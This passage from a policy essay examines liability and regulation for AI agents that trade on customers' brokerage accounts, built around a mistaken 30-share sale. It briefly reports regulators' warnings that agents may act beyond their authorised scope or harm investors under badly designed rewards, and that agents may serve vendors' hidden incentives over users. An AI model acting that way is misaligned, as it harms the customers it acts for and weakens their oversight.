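Robinhood's terms are the clearest statement of this position, as they hold customers responsible for every trade their agents make. In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, two Democratic members of Congress summarised the disclaimers that come with such products (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Brokers might not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and they don't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

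There is a good case for this when the customer brings an outside agent. The customer chose the agent, wrote the instruction and decided how much money to expose. The broker saw only an ordinary order to sell 30 shares. To catch the mistake, it would have needed to know what the customer told another company's chatbot, and many customers would not want their broker reading those conversations.

Refunds would also encourage customers to report only the mistakes that lost them money. A customer whose shares rose to $55 after the mistaken sale would claim $151.50, while one whose shares fell to $45 would keep quiet. The firm would cover customers' losses without sharing in their gains. It could reduce the cost by offering refunds for only a few days, but customers who seldom check their accounts would miss the deadline.

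The weak point is that the customer becomes the only person watching. Vanguard's clients came to log in less often, and agent users will probably do the same if the first months go well. In the example, checking after three weeks instead of within the hour makes a difference of about $150. Approval requests would help, since the customer could see that the shares had not fallen. According to The News International, limits of this kind are becoming standard, including caps on order size and approval before an agent sells long-term holdings. But a customer who wants an agent to act overnight has to give up approving its trades beforehand.

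It is also debatable whether the customer authorised the sale, since the instruction allowed one after a 10% fall and there was no fall. A human broker who sold when an order's condition had not been met would normally have to correct the error. If the agent is treated as the customer's tool, the customer bears the cost of the same error. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on Robinhood's launch, argues that questions of responsibility and supervision become immediate once an AI assistant carries out trades.

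### A registered firm answers for the agent

People already delegate to lawyers and estate agents without watching them closely. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues attribute this to fiduciary duties and other forms of accountability, which make it reasonable to trust someone whose work you can't fully check. On this reasoning, the less a customer watches an agent, the more legal duties matter.

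Several of Foster and Sherman's 13 questions suggest a possible rule, though they did not propose one. They asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether it would have to act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of its own obligations. These include Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to put retail customers' interests first when making recommendations. A broker that says it makes no recommendations can argue that the regulation doesn't apply.

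The lawmakers worried that a model may lack information about the customer's finances or when the customer will need the money, and that its training data may favour certain companies or products. Like Roberts, they also worried about many agents trading the same way at once. Foster and Sherman urged the SEC to return to the issues in its abandoned 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest.

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Investment Advisers Act does not cover publishers of genuine newsletters that don't tailor their advice to individual readers. An agent that reads one customer's holdings and proposes trades for that account is much closer to an adviser than to a newsletter. The company that makes the underlying model has a better argument that it is not an adviser, because it sells the same model to students and programmers and may not know when somebody is using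 it to trade.

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech published in May 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) said firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use them. That principle could settle part of the question of who should oversee AI agents that handle money. Atkins described AI as the latest in a line of tools that includes the telegraph and the ticker tape, and rejected the idea that it needs an entirely new set of rules. He also said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use.

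Atkins's principle is hard to apply when it is unclear who deployed the tool. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) pointed out that the principle works when a broker builds the agent, but not when the customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account. The following month, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, and those look like tools that the broker deploys. Applying the principle to them would make Robinhood responsible for the mistaken sale, contrary to its terms. The principle does not clearly establish who is responsible when the customer connects the agent.

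The lawmakers wanted replies by July 31, and elmerdata.ai had found no public ones by August 13. Agencies often answer such letters late or privately, so the lack of a public reply is weak evidence of what the SEC will decide. Brokers have not waited for the SEC. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* dates the launch of Public's agents to March 31 and SoFi's tool to late June.

A fiduciary duty would give the customer in the example a better claim, but the customer would still have to show that selling on one unchecked web price was careless. Few people would go to arbitration over $151.50, so the practical remedy would be an SEC case on behalf of many customers, like the one over Betterment's missed tax savings.

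Such a case usually begins with an inspection, so examiners need a firm they have the power to inspect. SEC examiners cover more than 34,000 registrants, including advisers and brokers (SEC, 2026), and they took part in most of the cases against robo-advisers. They can see the sale at $49.95 in Robinhood's records. But the AI companies whose models make the decisions have operated largely outside securities regulation, as Foster and Sherman noted, so examiners have no routine way to see the $44. This gap is the strongest argument for registering someone who controls the agent's records, even if the law leaves the loss with the customer.

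Registration doesn't guarantee that the SEC will examine an adviser. Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists advisers that have never been examined among the agency's continuing priorities. Still, the SEC eventually penalised Wealthfront for its false claim about monitoring, which would have been much harder if it could not inspect the company.

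### Agents built to be loyal

A third group wants to build the protection into the agent. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a joint project with Consumer Reports, says companies may optimise agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives instead of their users. The project aims to make agents "loyal by design", meaning they act transparently, securely and in the consumer's best interests. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* says a loyal shopping agent would understand what the user intends, behave in ways the user can explain and expect, and resist hidden kickbacks.

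Consumer Reports and its partners plan to measure whether AI agents are loyal to consumers. Consumer Reports' goals include prototypes of agents that consumers authorise to act for them and benchmarks for a "duty of loyalty". It has also published a standard for AI in consumer finance that focuses on whether people can trust what a product tells them, whether it works for them or for the company, and whether they stay in control when it acts. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion with the GliaNet Alliance, which runs a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries. The participants wanted market pressure to reward loyal agents, much as safety ratings help people choose a car.

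Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa among those represented at the project's second workshop. Their help makes a standard more likely to work with real products, but they also have an interest in keeping it easy to meet. So far, AI companies have promised users less than the project aims for. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of legal tests he wrote for the project, found that AI providers generally don't agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries.

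A loyal agent could still have sold the 30 shares. The agent that sold them had no hidden incentive and was trying to do what its user asked, but it mistakenly trusted a web page. Loyalty would matter more after the sale, because a loyal agent would tell the customer about the error even if that led to a claim against its supplier. It would also matter if the supplier earned money on each trade, because the agent might then have a reason to accept a doubtful price.

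Certification could reduce agents' errors if testers checked competence as well as loyalty. They could show an agent 1,000 false prices and count how often it sells without consulting a second source. If it fails 10 times, its error rate is 1%. At that rate, an agent managing 200,000 accounts, each with one false price a year, would make about 2,000 mistaken sales. Buyers could compare error rates between agents, which is more useful than a promise to act in good faith. But the result would apply only to the version tested, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

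Unless the supplier's contract promises compensation, the customer of a certified agent still bears the $151.50 loss and can at most argue that the company misled buyers about what the certificate meant. A certifier could require suppliers to refund losses from faults they control and to give customers the agent's records on request. Without these requirements, certification would help customers choose an agent but would do little for them when the agent fails.

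### FINRA, Britain and the European Union

FINRA made AI agents a separate topic for the first time in December 2025. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warned that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Greg Ruppert, the FINRA executive responsible for the subject, later listed other risks in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*: an agent's chain of steps can be hard to trace, a general-purpose agent may lack financial knowledge, and a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. Neither publication changes the law, and Ruppert stressed that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

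FINRA has been more specific about records. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), firms should consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, and having people check for errors. A broker that did this for the agents in its app would have a record of the $44. FINRA has no authority over an AI company that only supplies a customer's outside agent.

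The next edition came out on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told it they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggested that firms limit what agents can reach, keep detailed activity logs, decide who has authority to shut an agent down, and give agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. This advice seems inconsistent with products designed to let agents trade and pay. FINRA probably had firms' own agents in mind, since its earlier observations concerned how firms use AI in their work. If so, it recommends stricter limits on a broker's own agents than those that apply by default to its customers' agents.

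The SEC's inspectors have written less about agents. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that their priorities for the year to September 2027 again begin with fiduciary duty and conflicts of interest, and replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In its announcement, the SEC promises attention to advanced technologies that may affect investor protection, but it sets no expectations for agents that customers connect.

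Britain has gone further in describing the problem. The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030, and published the result in July 2026. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that the overall framework "remains sound", including the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm. Mills sorted uses of AI by the human's role, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who only monitors what it does. In his terms, a Robinhood customer who keeps approval on is an approver, and one who switches it off becomes an observer. He wrote that as people move from operator toward observer, it gets harder to trace who is accountable, especially when models change and firms rely on outside suppliers.

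Mills also worried about tools outside the FCA's perimeter, the boundary around activities that require its authorisation. About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise that formal routes to compensation will not apply. If an authorised firm's own agent made the mistaken sale, the customer could complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but that route may not be available for the part of the service that an outside chatbot got wrong. The FCA's board decides which of Mills's recommendations to adopt. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its note *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to review the perimeter within three to six months and to publish examples of good and poor practice.

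The EU's rule on electronic systems leaves the firm responsible. In a May 2024 statement on AI, the European Securities and Markets Authority likewise held a firm's management responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Both positions assume that the firm runs the tool. The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to major AI assistants that can start trades for customers, which also raises the question of who deployed the tool. A broker that only carries out a customer's order in ordinary shares has far fewer checks to make than one that gives advice.

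### What heavier duties would cost small savers

Atkins argued that a regulator can stifle useful inventions through cost and uncertainty, and that AI gives sophisticated tools to investors who previously lacked them. He also warned against driving new services abroad, citing the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Americans used although it was based outside the United States. A customer who can't get an agent from a registered broker might connect one to an offshore platform that American regulators can't inspect.

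The cost argument is strongest for small firms and small accounts. If registration, record-keeping and legal advice cost a company $200,000 a year, an invented figure, that would be 20 cents per customer for a company with a million customers and $200 for one with 1,000. The $200 would be 16% of a $1,250 account, which is near the low end of the range for the average agentic balance at Robinhood. Heavy duties could therefore leave the market to a few large companies, or lead suppliers to refuse customers with little money.

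Robo-advisers give a reason to doubt that a fiduciary duty alone would shut out people with little to invest. Wealthfront and Betterment both owed one while they accepted small accounts. Their software could meet the duty cheaply because it gave every client the same questionnaire and chose from a short list of portfolios. An agent that can buy almost any share is harder to check in advance, so the same duty would cost its supplier more. Part of that cost would reflect real risk to customers, and someone with $1,500 is less able to absorb a mistake than someone with $150,000.

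People can also lose money when they go without help. Mills reported that only 9% of British consumers used traditional advice and that £300 billion sat in low-interest accounts. If half of that money earned two percentage points more, savers would gain £3 billion a year. An agent could help by moving cash to a better savings account, without choosing any shares, and the customer could check the new interest rate in a minute. Mills noted that if enough people used such agents, the constant movement of money could in theory change how banks price savings.

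Regulators could therefore require less of an agent that only moves cash between insured accounts in its owner's name than of one that picks investments. The cheapest useful rule for an agent that picks investments would be to keep a record of the information behind each trade and give it to the customer on request. This would cost little per account, and the record would have shown the customer in the example the $44.
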